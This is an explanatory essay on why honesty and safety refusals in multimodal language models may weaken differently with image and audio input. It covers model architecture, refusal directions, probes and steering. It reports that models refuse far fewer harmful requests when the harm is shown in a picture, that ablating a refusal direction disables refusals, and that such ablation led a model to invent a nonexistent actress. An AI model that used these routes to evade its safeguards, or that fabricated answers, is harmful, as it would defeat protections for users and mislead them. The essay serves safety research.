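# Why honesty might transfer to images and sound differently from safety refusals

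## How images and sound are added to a language model

A multimodal language model accepts images, video or sound as well as text, and answers in text. Most begin as text-only models. A developer trains a network on a very large body of writing, trains it further to behave as an assistant, and then attaches a component that converts images or recordings into a form the network can process. By that last step, the assistant already refuses some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and sometimes says that it does not know an answer.

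Language models learn both honesty and safety refusals largely from training on text, and both may weaken when the input is an image or sound. One argument is that they should weaken in different ways, because refusal depends on recognizing harmful content, while honesty depends on the model's access to its own state of knowledge. No published study appears to test the whole argument. The evidence comes from separate work on vision, video and speech models, and understanding it requires some familiarity with how these models work and with a few methods for examining their internal workings.

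### From photograph to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a vision-language model (a multimodal model for images) with an unusually simple design. Later that year, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an improved version, LLaVA-1.5. Current commercial systems are far more capable, but researchers still use LLaVA-1.5 as a test case because the details of how it was built are public. Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photo of a dog on a beach and asks what breed the dog is.

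The photo goes first to the encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors, or lists of numbers. LLaVA-1.5 borrows its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, each 14 pixels square, and produces one vector for each of the 576 patches. In the seven-billion-parameter version, according to the training details in *OnceSelect* (2026), each of these vectors has 1,024 numbers, while the language model's vectors have 4,096.

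A small trained module, the connector, bridges the two sizes. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's vectors, $W$ for the matrix and $H_v$ for the result. At the sizes just given, $W$ would hold about 4.2 million numbers, compared with the language model's seven billion. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, which can also learn nonlinear mappings.

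The connector's output then enters the backbone, the language model that writes the answer. LLaVA's backbone is Vicuna, an open chat model. Normally a backbone receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each in a fixed table. The 576 image vectors skip the table. They sit in the same sequence as the vectors for the user's question, but none of them has to match the vector of any word. The backbone writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

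$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The backbone has to use those vectors to recognize anything in the picture, whether a breed or a weapon, because it never receives a written description of the dog.

### The same design for speech

Sound is added the same way. Many speech models take their encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) attached Whisper's encoder to Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba. Their software converts a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands over time. The encoder turns the spectrogram into vectors, and a pooling step halves their number, so each remaining vector covers about 40 milliseconds of sound. Whisper pads or trims its input to thirty seconds,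 so the language model receives 750 audio vectors per clip (*Stride-k Subsampling*, 2026).

Ultravox, from Fixie.ai, connects a Whisper encoder to one of several backbones, including Llama, Meta's family of open models. According to the *Model Card for Ultravox*, the prompt marks the recording's position with a placeholder, which the software replaces with the audio vectors before the backbone runs.

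Not every model has these parts. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes training an audio encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of sound instead of using Whisper's. Some unified models in Google's Gemma family have no separate acoustic encoder and project raw waveforms directly into the backbone's input space, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026).

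### What training changes and what it leaves alone

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 pairs of images and captions to train only the connector, so that it would convert image vectors into a form the backbone could use. In the second, they trained the connector and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The encoder was frozen throughout, meaning that its weights did not change. LLaVA-1.5 kept the two stages but used different data. When *MobileCLIP2* (2025) reused that recipe, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was fifty times smaller in the second stage than in the first.

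Other developers leave the backbone unchanged. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers updated the image encoder but "intentionally" did not update the language model. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes SLAM, a popular speech recipe that trains only the connector. Developers usually do this to protect what the backbone can already do. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) gives the reason as preventing catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities.

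| Model and stage | Encoder | Connector | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, first stage | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA, second stage | frozen | trained | trained |
| Llama 3, vision | trained | trained | frozen |
| SLAM recipe, speech | usually frozen | trained | frozen |
| Ultravox v0.6 | trained | trained | frozen |
| Qwen2-Audio | trained | trained | trained |

The word "frozen" can also describe a backbone that is only partly frozen. In the training runs of *OnceSelect*, the backbone's original weights stay fixed, but training adjusts small extra matrices added to every attention and feed-forward layer, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The model's behaviour can still change, because every layer now computes something slightly different.

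### Where refusals and honesty come from

The backbone typically learns the structure of language and a large store of facts during pre-training on text, and developers add safety measures afterwards, in post-training, as Meta describes for Llama 3. Learning to refuse requires training on unsafe requests. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out that unsafe images and videos are much harder to collect than unsafe text. As a result, they write, multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the backbone and receive little safety training of their own.

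What a model inherits from its text-only backbone depends on the training. Ultravox keeps its backbone frozen, so a typed question with no recording attached passes through the same weights as it would in the text-only model. The old dispositions (stable tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input) therefore remain intact for typed questions. The weights are also the same for a recording, but text post-training never covered that kind of input, so a recording may not trigger the refusal even though it is still in the network.

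Fixie.ai trains Ultravox to respond to speech as its backbone language model responds to the same words in text. The backbone assigns a score to every possible next token, and Ultravox learns to reproduce those scores from audio. If the match were perfect, a spoken request would get the same refusal as a typed one. The developers applied no preference tuning (training on human judgments of which answer is better) to this version of the model, which makes it a clear case of inheriting behavior from the backbone. However, matching responses to text can't teach the model how to respond to anything a transcript leaves out, such as a threatening tone of voice.

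Chu and colleagues trained both the encoder and the backbone of Qwen2-Audio, then fine-tuned the model on audio instructions. They finished with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of responses that people marked as good relative to those they marked as bad. They say this last step improved the model's factuality and adherence to desired behaviour. If Qwen2-Audio declines a spoken request, it may have learned to do so from text, from audio training, or from both.

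Honesty carries over from the language model as refusal does, but it involves more than refusal. The backbone holds most of the facts a model can recall, and text post-training shapes when the model admits that it doesn't know something. Image training may add very little practice at this. To build the conversational part of LLaVA's instruction data, Liu and colleagues gave captions and object coordinates, but not the images, to a text-only version of GPT-4 and had it write questions and answers. They kept only questions with definite answers. A model trained on those 58,000 conversations gets plenty of practice at answering and hardly any at saying that the image doesn't show the answer. Ultravox is a small exception, because its developers used audio training to teach recent versions to output a fixed noise marker when a recording contains no clear speech.

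How much freezing the backbone matters is open to dispute. Billa (2026) argues in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* that a model trained mostly on text scores possible answers in a way shaped by text, whether or not later training changed the backbone, and that the training objective determines what the model can extract from an image or a recording. Freezing preserves what the backbone already does with text, while the objective determines how much information from an image can affect that behavior.

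### Directions, probes and steering

Much of the evidence on honesty and refusal comes from the backbone's activations, which are the vectors each layer produces at every position in the input sequence. In LLaVA's smaller backbone, each vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers look for directions in that space along which some property varies, such as whether a request is harmful.

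The commonest way to find one is to subtract one average from another. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses this method with harmful and harmless instructions. If $H$ is the set of activations for harmful requests and $B$ the set for harmless ones, at the same layer and position, the difference-of-means direction is

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} h \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{h \in B} h$$

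The vector points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Its meaning depends on the two sets, so if the harmful requests are also longer, the vector partly reflects request length. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) builds its direction from questions that a model refused and questions that it answered, and matches the two sets by type of question to limit the effect of such unrelated differences.

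In a two-dimensional example, two harmful requests might produce the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless ones (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is $r$ = (3, 4). Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The distance of any activation $(x, y)$ along this direction is $0.6x + 0.8y$, which is 3.9 for the midpoint between the two averages.

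A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear form as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation and training determines $W$ and $b$. In the toy case, we can skip training, set $W$ to $\hat{r}$ and $b$ to −3.9, and have $g$ output "harmful" when $Wh + b$ is above zero.

Steering changes the activation while the model runs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives formulas for the two basic operations. Adding the direction, $h + \alpha\hat{r}$, pushes the model toward refusal with strength $\alpha$. Ablating it, $h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\hat{r}$, removes the part of the activation along the direction. The table applies both operations to a photograph whose activation is (2, 2), with $\alpha$ = 2 for the addition.

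| Input | Activation | Position along the direction | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request 1 | (3, 5) | 5.8 | +1.9 |
| Harmful request 2 | (5, 5) | 7.0 | +3.1 |
| Harmless request 1 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −3.1 |
| Harmless request 2 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| Photograph | (2, 2) | 2.8 | −1.1 |
| Photograph, direction added | (3.2, 3.6) | 4.8 | +0.9 |
| Photograph, direction ablated | (0.32, −0.24) | 0 | −3.9 |

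D'Incà and colleagues start from a variant, $h + \alpha(h \cdot \hat{r})\hat{r}$, in which the amount added is proportional to the activation's position along the direction. With $\alpha$ = 1, the photograph's activation would move from 2.8 to 5.6, while an activation below zero would move further from refusal.

A direction found in text can give wrong results when researchers apply it to images. If every photograph shifted the activation by (2, 3), whatever it showed, a harmless input at (0, 1) would land at (2, 4). Its score would rise from −3.1 to +0.5, and the probe would classify it as harmful even though its content had not changed.

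A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, not that the model uses it. In the toy data, a probe that ignored $x$ and checked only whether $y$ is above 3 would also classify all four requests correctly, so a probe's success doesn't show which of the two readings, if either, affects the model's answer. Information can also be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) points out that a probe may recover a property accurately even when the task does not require it.

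Steering tests cause and effect more directly, since the researcher changes the activation and watches the output. But as Suresh and colleagues caution about their own direction, showing that a direction can influence behaviour does not show that the unmodified model uses it to make decisions.

### Three ways of declining to answer

When a multimodal model declines to answer, why it declines matters as much as whether it does. Suresh and colleagues sort responses by the reason given, capturing distinctions that many refusal counts miss.

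In a safety refusal, a model declines to help because the request is harmful. For example, a user photographs the bottles under a kitchen sink and asks how to make a poisonous gas from them, and the model replies that it will not help with something that could hurt people.

A model abstains when it withholds an answer because it lacks the evidence or the knowledge. For example, if a user sends a photo of a bus stop with the timetable out of frame and asks when the next bus leaves, the model replies that the picture does not show the departure times. Suresh and colleagues' category covers only missing or unusable visual evidence, including questions that assume something the picture does not support. Abstention in the wider sense also includes cases where the picture is clear but the model does not know the fact, such as the year a plainly visible church was built.

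A refusal without a reason gives neither ground. If the model answers the same question about the bus by saying only that it is sorry and cannot help, we can't tell whether it noticed that the timetable is missing or picked up a general habit of apologizing.

Some responses contain the language of refusal and then attempt an answer anyway, and Suresh and colleagues flag those separately. The reason a model gives for refusing is also not necessarily what caused the refusal. D'Incà and colleagues, following earlier work, count a response as a refusal when it matches a stock phrase such as "I am sorry". This method is workable when every test request is harmful. On a mixed set of questions, it would not distinguish an apologetic abstention from a safety refusal, and it could miss an abstention in which the model says politely, without apologizing, that the timetable is out of view.

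## The argument and what it predicts

The argument about images and sound starts from the difference between refusing a harmful request and abstaining for lack of knowledge or evidence. It runs in four steps:

1. A representation of harm in the input triggers a safety refusal.
2. The model's knowledge state drives its honesty and its calibration (how well its confidence matches the rate at which it is right). The knowledge state covers what the model has stored, what the present input establishes, and how reliably the model perceives that input.
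3. A new encoder changes the form in which content reaches the backbone, and leaves stored knowledge largely in place.
4. The two dispositions should therefore fail under different conditions.

Researchers have stated or assumed each step separately. No paper appears to put all four together.

### Where the premises come from

The main evidence for the first premise comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refused fewer after the researchers removed one direction from the activations at every layer and position. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. The experiment shows that this direction controls refusal, but doesn't establish that it is the model's representation of harm.

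The clearest support for the second premise comes from *Do I Know This Entity?*, which used sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many separate features) to look for signs that a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering the model along the directions found this way made it decline questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't. This result is about stored facts and doesn't show how a model judges what it can conclude from its current input.

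Researchers have studied the first half of the third premise more directly than the second. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) compares the image vectors inside a vision-language model with a region of its activation space built from unsafe keywords, and finds that the vectors for harmful images are too far from that region. The second half, that stored knowledge stays in the same place, is true by construction when the backbone is frozen. When developers train the backbone too, the closest evidence comes from text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped where Llama-3.1-8B stores simple facts, such as which country a city is in, before and after post-training. The two maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Training on images is a different kind of change, so this supports the premise only by analogy.

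The closest anyone has come to the fourth step is a remark in *Dr. No* by Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026). They steered a vision-language model to abstain more often, and called safety refusal the nearest analogue to abstention but with a different cause, since a model refuses because the request is harmful and abstains because the evidence is insufficient. They did not ask whether an encoder weakens the two differently. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a text model, but does not test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction.

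### A signal and a rule

Each disposition can be written as a signal followed by a decision rule. Let $s_H(x)$ be the strength of the harm signal for an input $x$, and $s_K(x)$ the strength of the signal that the model has what it needs to answer. Then

$$\text{refuse if } s_H(x) > \tau_H, \qquad \text{abstain if } s_K(x) < \tau_K$$

where the thresholds $\tau_H$ and $\tau_K$ stand for whatever training taught the model to do with each signal. No real model compares two numbers this neatly. The scheme is a way to keep track of what has failed.

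The model refuses when the harm signal is above its threshold and abstains when the knowledge signal is below its threshold. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5, a typed request has a harm signal of 0.8, and a typed question has a knowledge signal of 0.7. The model refuses the request and answers the question. If a picture lowers both signals by 0.4, to 0.4 and 0.3, the model helps with the harmful request and abstains on the question. Weakening both signals should therefore make a model less safe and more cautious about facts. If the model instead answers a question it should abstain on, either the knowledge signal is too high or the model is not applying the abstention rule to it.

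Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that a text model's harm signal can be present without triggering its refusal rule. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. Harmful instructions that the model had followed tended to group with other harmful instructions at the earlier position, but with instructions the model had accepted at the later one.

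They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though such steering makes models refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal intact, as did some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). According to *HARC* (2026), jailbreaks can suppress both directions, and its remedy is to train a model so that the two move together.

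These results complicate the first premise. The single direction that controls refusal may reflect the refusal rule more than the harm signal, so a study that measures only that direction could miss a harm signal that is still present.

Honesty can also fail at either point. The steering in *Do I Know This Entity?* corrupts the signal, and the model invents facts. Suresh and colleagues changed only the instructions given to InternVL3-2B, a small vision-language model. It initially declined 13.9% of questions that could not be answered from the image. When they added a sentence asking it to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence, it declined 40.9% of the same questions. A vaguer sentence, asking it to refuse whatever should not be answered, raised the figure to 55.3%. Some of the increase may therefore come from a greater readiness to decline, rather than better use of a signal that evidence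 is missing.

### How far the two dispositions overlap

The fourth step would fail if refusal and honesty depended on the same mechanisms in the model, because anything that damaged those mechanisms would weaken both. Studies of text models suggest that refusal and honesty share at least some mechanisms.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. The model cannot know the answer if the person is fictional, and should not help if the person is real and the number is private. Each of these two prompts has a near-identical partner that the model should answer. Subtracting the partner's activations from those of the prompt it matches gives one direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most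 similar, their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction midway between the two. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine similarity between the directions, because two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ always have a component of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ along the line midway between them. When $c$ is 0.70, for example, the component is 0.92.

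A probe that Son and colleagues trained on safety refusals sorted the knowledge prompts with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The grounds for refusing became distinguishable mainly in the last layers, and they conclude that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason. They kept only prompt sets on which all six models behaved correctly, so their results describe working refusals and can't show which part fails first.

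The overlap looks much smaller in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026). In Qwen3-4B, a text model, the direction for harmful requests and the direction for questions about invented entities had a cosine similarity of 0.19. That is still well above chance, because two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. Some of the gap between the studies may be because Son and colleagues matched topics across the two kinds of refusal, while Itai and colleagues drew their harmful requests and factual questions from different datasets.

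Even with the smaller overlap, an intervention aimed at safety made the model less honest. When Itai and colleagues asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model could not recall such a character. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress who does not exist.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

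The studies together fit an account in which two signals feed into a partly shared rule. The fourth step of the argument can still hold if attaching an encoder disturbs the signals but not the shared rule.

### A bomb and a monument

Suppose one user types "How do I make a bomb?" Another attaches a picture of a bomb and types "How do I make the object in this picture?" *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example. The comparison is fair only if both versions ask for the same thing, since a model should refuse a vaguer request less often. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two commercial models to compare the typed and pictured versions of 972 prompts. GPT-5.4-mini rated 97% of the unsafe pairs as having the same intent, and Gemini-3-Flash rated 98% that way.

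When the request is typed, the word "bomb" is in a form that safety training covered, so the harm signal is strong and the model refuses. When a picture replaces that word, the remaining typed words are harmless, and the backbone has to recover the bomb from the image vectors and connect it with the word "make". If those vectors identify the object but lie outside the region that text training associated with harm, the signal stays weak and the model helps.

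*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) considers even harder requests, in which the text and the image are each safe alone but harmful together. For example, a photo of a neighbour's front door is harmless, and so is a question about how a certain lock opens. Even a perfect description of the photo would contain no harmful word, so the model has to infer the harm from the photo and the question together.

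Suppose a user asks when the Brandenburg Gate was finished. The name leads to a stored date, the knowledge signal is strong, and the model answers. If the user asks about a small town's war memorial instead, the model may have no date stored, in which case an honest model replies that it doesn't know. If the user sends a photograph and asks "When was this finished?", the backbone has to identify the monument first. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) locates the bottleneck in such questions at this step.

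| | Harmful request with a picture | Question about a photographed monument |
|---|---|---|
| What the backbone must recover | the object is a bomb | which monument it is |
| Signal | the request is dangerous | a date for this monument is in memory |
| Rule | refuse if the signal is strong | abstain if the signal is weak |
| Result if recovery fails | the model sees nothing to refuse and helps | the model dates the wrong monument, or says it can't identify this one |

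In the last row, the request looks harmless if the model misses the bomb, but if the model can't identify the monument, it can still answer honestly by saying so. The danger for honesty is that the model confidently mistakes the Gate for another monument, finds a date for that one, and has a strong knowledge signal about the wrong thing.

### Five predictions

If the first and third premises are right, refusals should fall when a picture or recording carries the harm, and return when researchers align the image representations with the text ones. The second half of this first prediction is harder to meet. Zhang and colleagues frame the choice as one between reactivating refusal and rebuilding it. If the refusal mechanism still works, developers need only get harmful pictures to trigger it, but if it is broken, the model has to learn refusal again. A successful repair must also leave harmless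 pictures alone, because pushing every picture toward refusal would raise the refusal rate without showing that the model had detected harm.

The second prediction is that once the model has correctly identified what a photograph shows, its sense of whether it knows the facts should work as it does for a typed name. To test this, researchers need to ask the same question in both forms and exclude the photographs that the model misidentified. Otherwise, they will mistake errors of perception for errors of self-knowledge. The model might also identify the Gate correctly from a photograph but less firmly than from a typed name, and it's unclear from the argument whether that would affect the knowledge signal.

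Third, honesty should fail when the model has to judge whether the image or recording contains the answer at all. A typed word reaches the backbone exactly as typed, so text training never taught the model how far to trust an encoder. The encoder may turn a blurred street sign into vectors much like those for a legible one. This prediction also assumes that practice with text does not carry over, which may be too strong an assumption. A text model can learn to say that a passage lacks the answer to a question, and some of that habit could transfer to images, though perhaps unevenly. Hasanov and colleagues found that their steering helped most when the question did not fit the image or the answer choices did not fit the question, and less when the right answer was missing from the choices.

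The fourth prediction is that text-only behaviour will stay the same unless training changes the backbone's weights. With a frozen backbone, as in Ultravox, this is almost guaranteed. If developers train the backbone too, the size of the change doesn't follow from the argument, but work on text models suggests that refusal may change more than the internal representation of truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues found that a direction separating true from false statements worked about as well whether they took it from the model before or after post-training. But removing the finished model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing a refusal direction taken from the model before post-training left them at 95%. Training on images might change refusal in the same way. The effect on calibration is less certain, because Du and colleagues could not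 explain changes in the model's confidence with the neurons they examined.

The last prediction is that repairing one disposition does not repair the other. Shifting a model's representations of weapon pictures back into the refusal region should not help it notice that a timetable is out of frame. This prediction can hold only for repairs to the signals, because the two dispositions seem to share part of a rule. A repair that makes the model more likely to decline any request would increase both safety refusals and abstentions, along with refusals of questions it should answer.

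### Two rival explanations

The common-damage explanation is that multimodal training weakens both dispositions through the same general overwriting of the backbone. The output-stage explanation is that the harm signal and the knowledge signal both survive inside the model but do not change its answer. Each explanation makes its own predictions on the five points.

| Prediction | Common damage | Output stage |
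|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusals fall when harm is shown, and return when image representations match text ones | Refusals fall for typed harm too, and realigning images restores little | Refusals fall although the harm signal is strong, and realigning that signal adds little |
| 2. After identification, the model's sense of what it knows works as in text | It is worse than in the original language model, for typed names as well as photographs | The signal works as in text, but the model answers anyway |
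| 3. Honesty fails on whether the image or recording contains the answer | It also fails on whether a written passage contains the answer | The model registers the missing evidence and still answers |
| 4. Text-only behaviour survives unless the weights changed | Agrees, and expects both dispositions to decline together where the weights did change | Expects survival if the fault is limited to images and sound; if the rule changed, behaviour declines while the signals stay intact |
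| 5. Repairing one disposition does not repair the other | Undoing the overwriting repairs both | Repairing a shared output rule repairs both; repairing separate rules does not |

Multimodal training can damage a model's handling of both text and images only if it changes the weights of the language backbone. If a model with a frozen backbone refuses less when the harmful content is in a picture, overwritten backbone weights can't be the reason. If the backbone was trained, the comparison has to include the original language model, because equal performance on monuments named in text and monuments shown in photographs would fit the argument but would also fit damage that had lowered both by the same amount.

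The output-stage explanation is harder to rule out because it often predicts the same answers. But when the model helps with a pictured bomb, the harm signal in its activations should be weak if the argument is right and strong if the output-stage explanation is right. A probe can measure that signal, but steering is the better test. Both explanations could also be partly right, since the encoder could drop some of the harm signal and later training could erode some of the refusal rule.

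### Is recognizing harm a kind of knowledge?

A critic could object that the contrast between harm and knowledge is false. To refuse a question about mixing the products under a kitchen sink, a model has to identify them and recall that they release a poisonous gas when combined. It is applying stored knowledge to something it has recognized, as it does when it gives the date of a monument. A model that didn't know about the gas would have no harm signal, however well its encoder worked.

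The objection is right that honesty and safety refusals both need recognition and recall, but they still differ in what comes afterwards. A safety refusal depends on facts about the world, such as what a mixture of chemicals does, whereas honesty depends on a fact about the model, namely whether it has the answer. A model can know the chemistry well and still have no reliable signal of where that knowledge ends.

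Recognizing what a picture shows is also not enough to make a model refuse. Zhang and colleagues examined the unsafe pictured requests that four models failed to refuse, and had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether the responses engaged with the unsafe intent. Between 83% and 98% of the responses did, at least in part. The models had usually understood what the user wanted, but they lacked either a harm signal strong enough to trigger refusal or a rule that acted on it.

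The objection does narrow the fifth prediction. A model that noticed it could not make out an object could ask what it was before explaining how to build it, so a better sense of its own perception would improve safety as well as honesty. A better encoder could also help the model recognize both the bomb and the monument. The repairs for honesty and safety should differ only after the model has recognized what it sees or hears.

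## Safety refusals when harm is shown rather than written

Models refuse less often when harmful content is shown in a picture than when it is typed. This fits the first prediction, which also says that refusals should return once the picture's representation matches that of the equivalent text. Evidence supports both parts. But most studies measure how close a model is to refusing, which is easier than measuring how strongly it registers harm, so they often can't show whether the model failed to register the harm or registered it and still didn't refuse.

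### Recognizing harm and declining

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers computed a candidate direction for every layer and each token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". Since the researchers chose the direction for its effect on refusals, they would have picked it whether it represented harm or the act of declining.

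Zhao and colleagues later found that text models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which mostly suggests that the refusal direction represents the act of declining. They examined the formatting tokens after the instruction because deleting those tokens makes a model refuse far fewer harmful instructions, even with the instructions unchanged. They also found that the harm direction varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does. Averaging over many kinds of harmful request may therefore preserve the refusal they have in common and blur the harm. In an online discussion, they say that the refusal direction mostly drives the stock words of refusal, but they leave open whether a model represents declining as anything more than producing those words.

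Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that reads the harm signal from the activations at the end of the instruction. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past the model's safety training. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, correctly classified 17.8%. So in many of these cases, the harm signal was present but did not trigger a refusal. With a picture, the same thing could happen, or the harm signal itself could be missing.

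### The same request, typed and pictured

*MMAligner* provides the best-matched comparison of typed and pictured requests. Two AI judges checked its paired prompts for matching intent. When part of the request was in a picture, refusal rates fell by an average of 31.6 percentage points across four open models, and two commercial models also refused less.

| Model | Typed unsafe requests refused | Pictured unsafe requests refused | Change in points |
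|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | −40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | −26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | −32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | −27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | −26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | −22.1 |

The average combines two different patterns. The LLaVA models refused fewer than half of the typed requests and almost none of the pictured ones, while Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision kept more than 60% of their refusals when the requests were pictured. The Llama result also matters for the common-damage explanation, because overwritten weights can't have caused its 27-point drop if Meta kept the backbone frozen, as it did in its earlier vision work on Llama 3.

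Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether the refusal mechanism still works on pictures. Using typed requests, they computed the direction from the model's average activations on safe requests to its average activations on unsafe requests that it refused. They then pushed the activations of 20 harmless pictured requests along this direction and recorded the smallest push that turned each answer into a refusal. The median of these pushes is the refusal boundary for pictures. They estimated a separate boundary for text because the push needed to trigger a refusal differs between text and pictures.

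Next they pushed 50 harmless requests containing pictures per model by the median amount, and the models refused 68 to 92% of them. Part of this result is expected, since a push that flips half of the calibration examples should flip about half of any similar set. Pushes of the same size in the opposite direction or at right angles are a more informative control, and they produced refusals in at most 18% of cases. The refusal rule the models learned from text still works when the input contains a picture.

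Harmful pictures often fail to push a model past the boundary where it starts refusing. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of typed unsafe requests lay beyond that boundary, compared with 43% of pictured ones. In LLaVA-1.5, the shares were 32% and zero. Because the boundary is defined by refusal, these figures largely restate the refusal rates in geometric terms. They show that the refusal signal is too weak for pictures, but not whether the harm signal behind it is also weak.

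*MMAligner*'s repair trains the model to move unsafe pictured requests past the boundary while leaving harmless ones in place. The average refusal rate for the unsafe requests rose to 99%, and general ability fell by less than 2%. This matches the second half of the first prediction, although training could have strengthened the refusal rule as well as the signal that reaches it.

### When an image makes a request look safer

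Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, came closer to measuring harm itself because they sorted requests by content rather than by the model's response. They found that adding an image shifts the activations toward those of safe requests, so the model represents a harmful request as safer than it is. They call this safety perception distortion.

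Zou and colleagues worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. For every request with an image, they made a text-only version in which a caption replaced the image. A linear probe trained on the text-only requests separated safe from unsafe with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. A probe trained and tested on the requests with images reached only about 65%. When they applied the text-trained probe to requests with images, it labelled as safe about 95% of the safe requests and about 70% of the unsafe ones.

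The distortion was larger for unsafe requests that the model answered than for those it refused. The shift in activations from caption to image had a cosine similarity with the direction from unsafe to safe text of above 0.7 for answered requests and below 0.2 for refused ones. A blank image also moved activations toward the safe side, so part of the effect comes from the presence of an image, whatever it shows.

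Zou and colleagues' correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction. If $x_{\text{img}}$ is the activation for the request with the image, $x_{\text{cap}}$ the activation for its captioned twin, and $s$ the direction from unsafe to safe text, the corrected activation is

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{img}} - \frac{(x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}}) \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s$$

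In the two-dimensional example used earlier, the photograph at (2, 2) has a position of 2.8 along the harm direction. Suppose the version with a caption in place of the photograph is the harmful request at (5, 5), whose position is 7.0. The image has then moved the request 4.2 units toward the safe side. ShiftDC moves the activation to (4.52, 5.36), restoring its position to 7.0 while keeping the part of the difference unrelated to safety.

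The correction always gives a picture the same safety position as its caption, so it can't show that the image vectors contained a usable harm signal. It shows only that the backbone responds better when the harm is in words. The captions may also exaggerate the contrast, because the captioning model received the user's request and could have stated something that the picture only implied.

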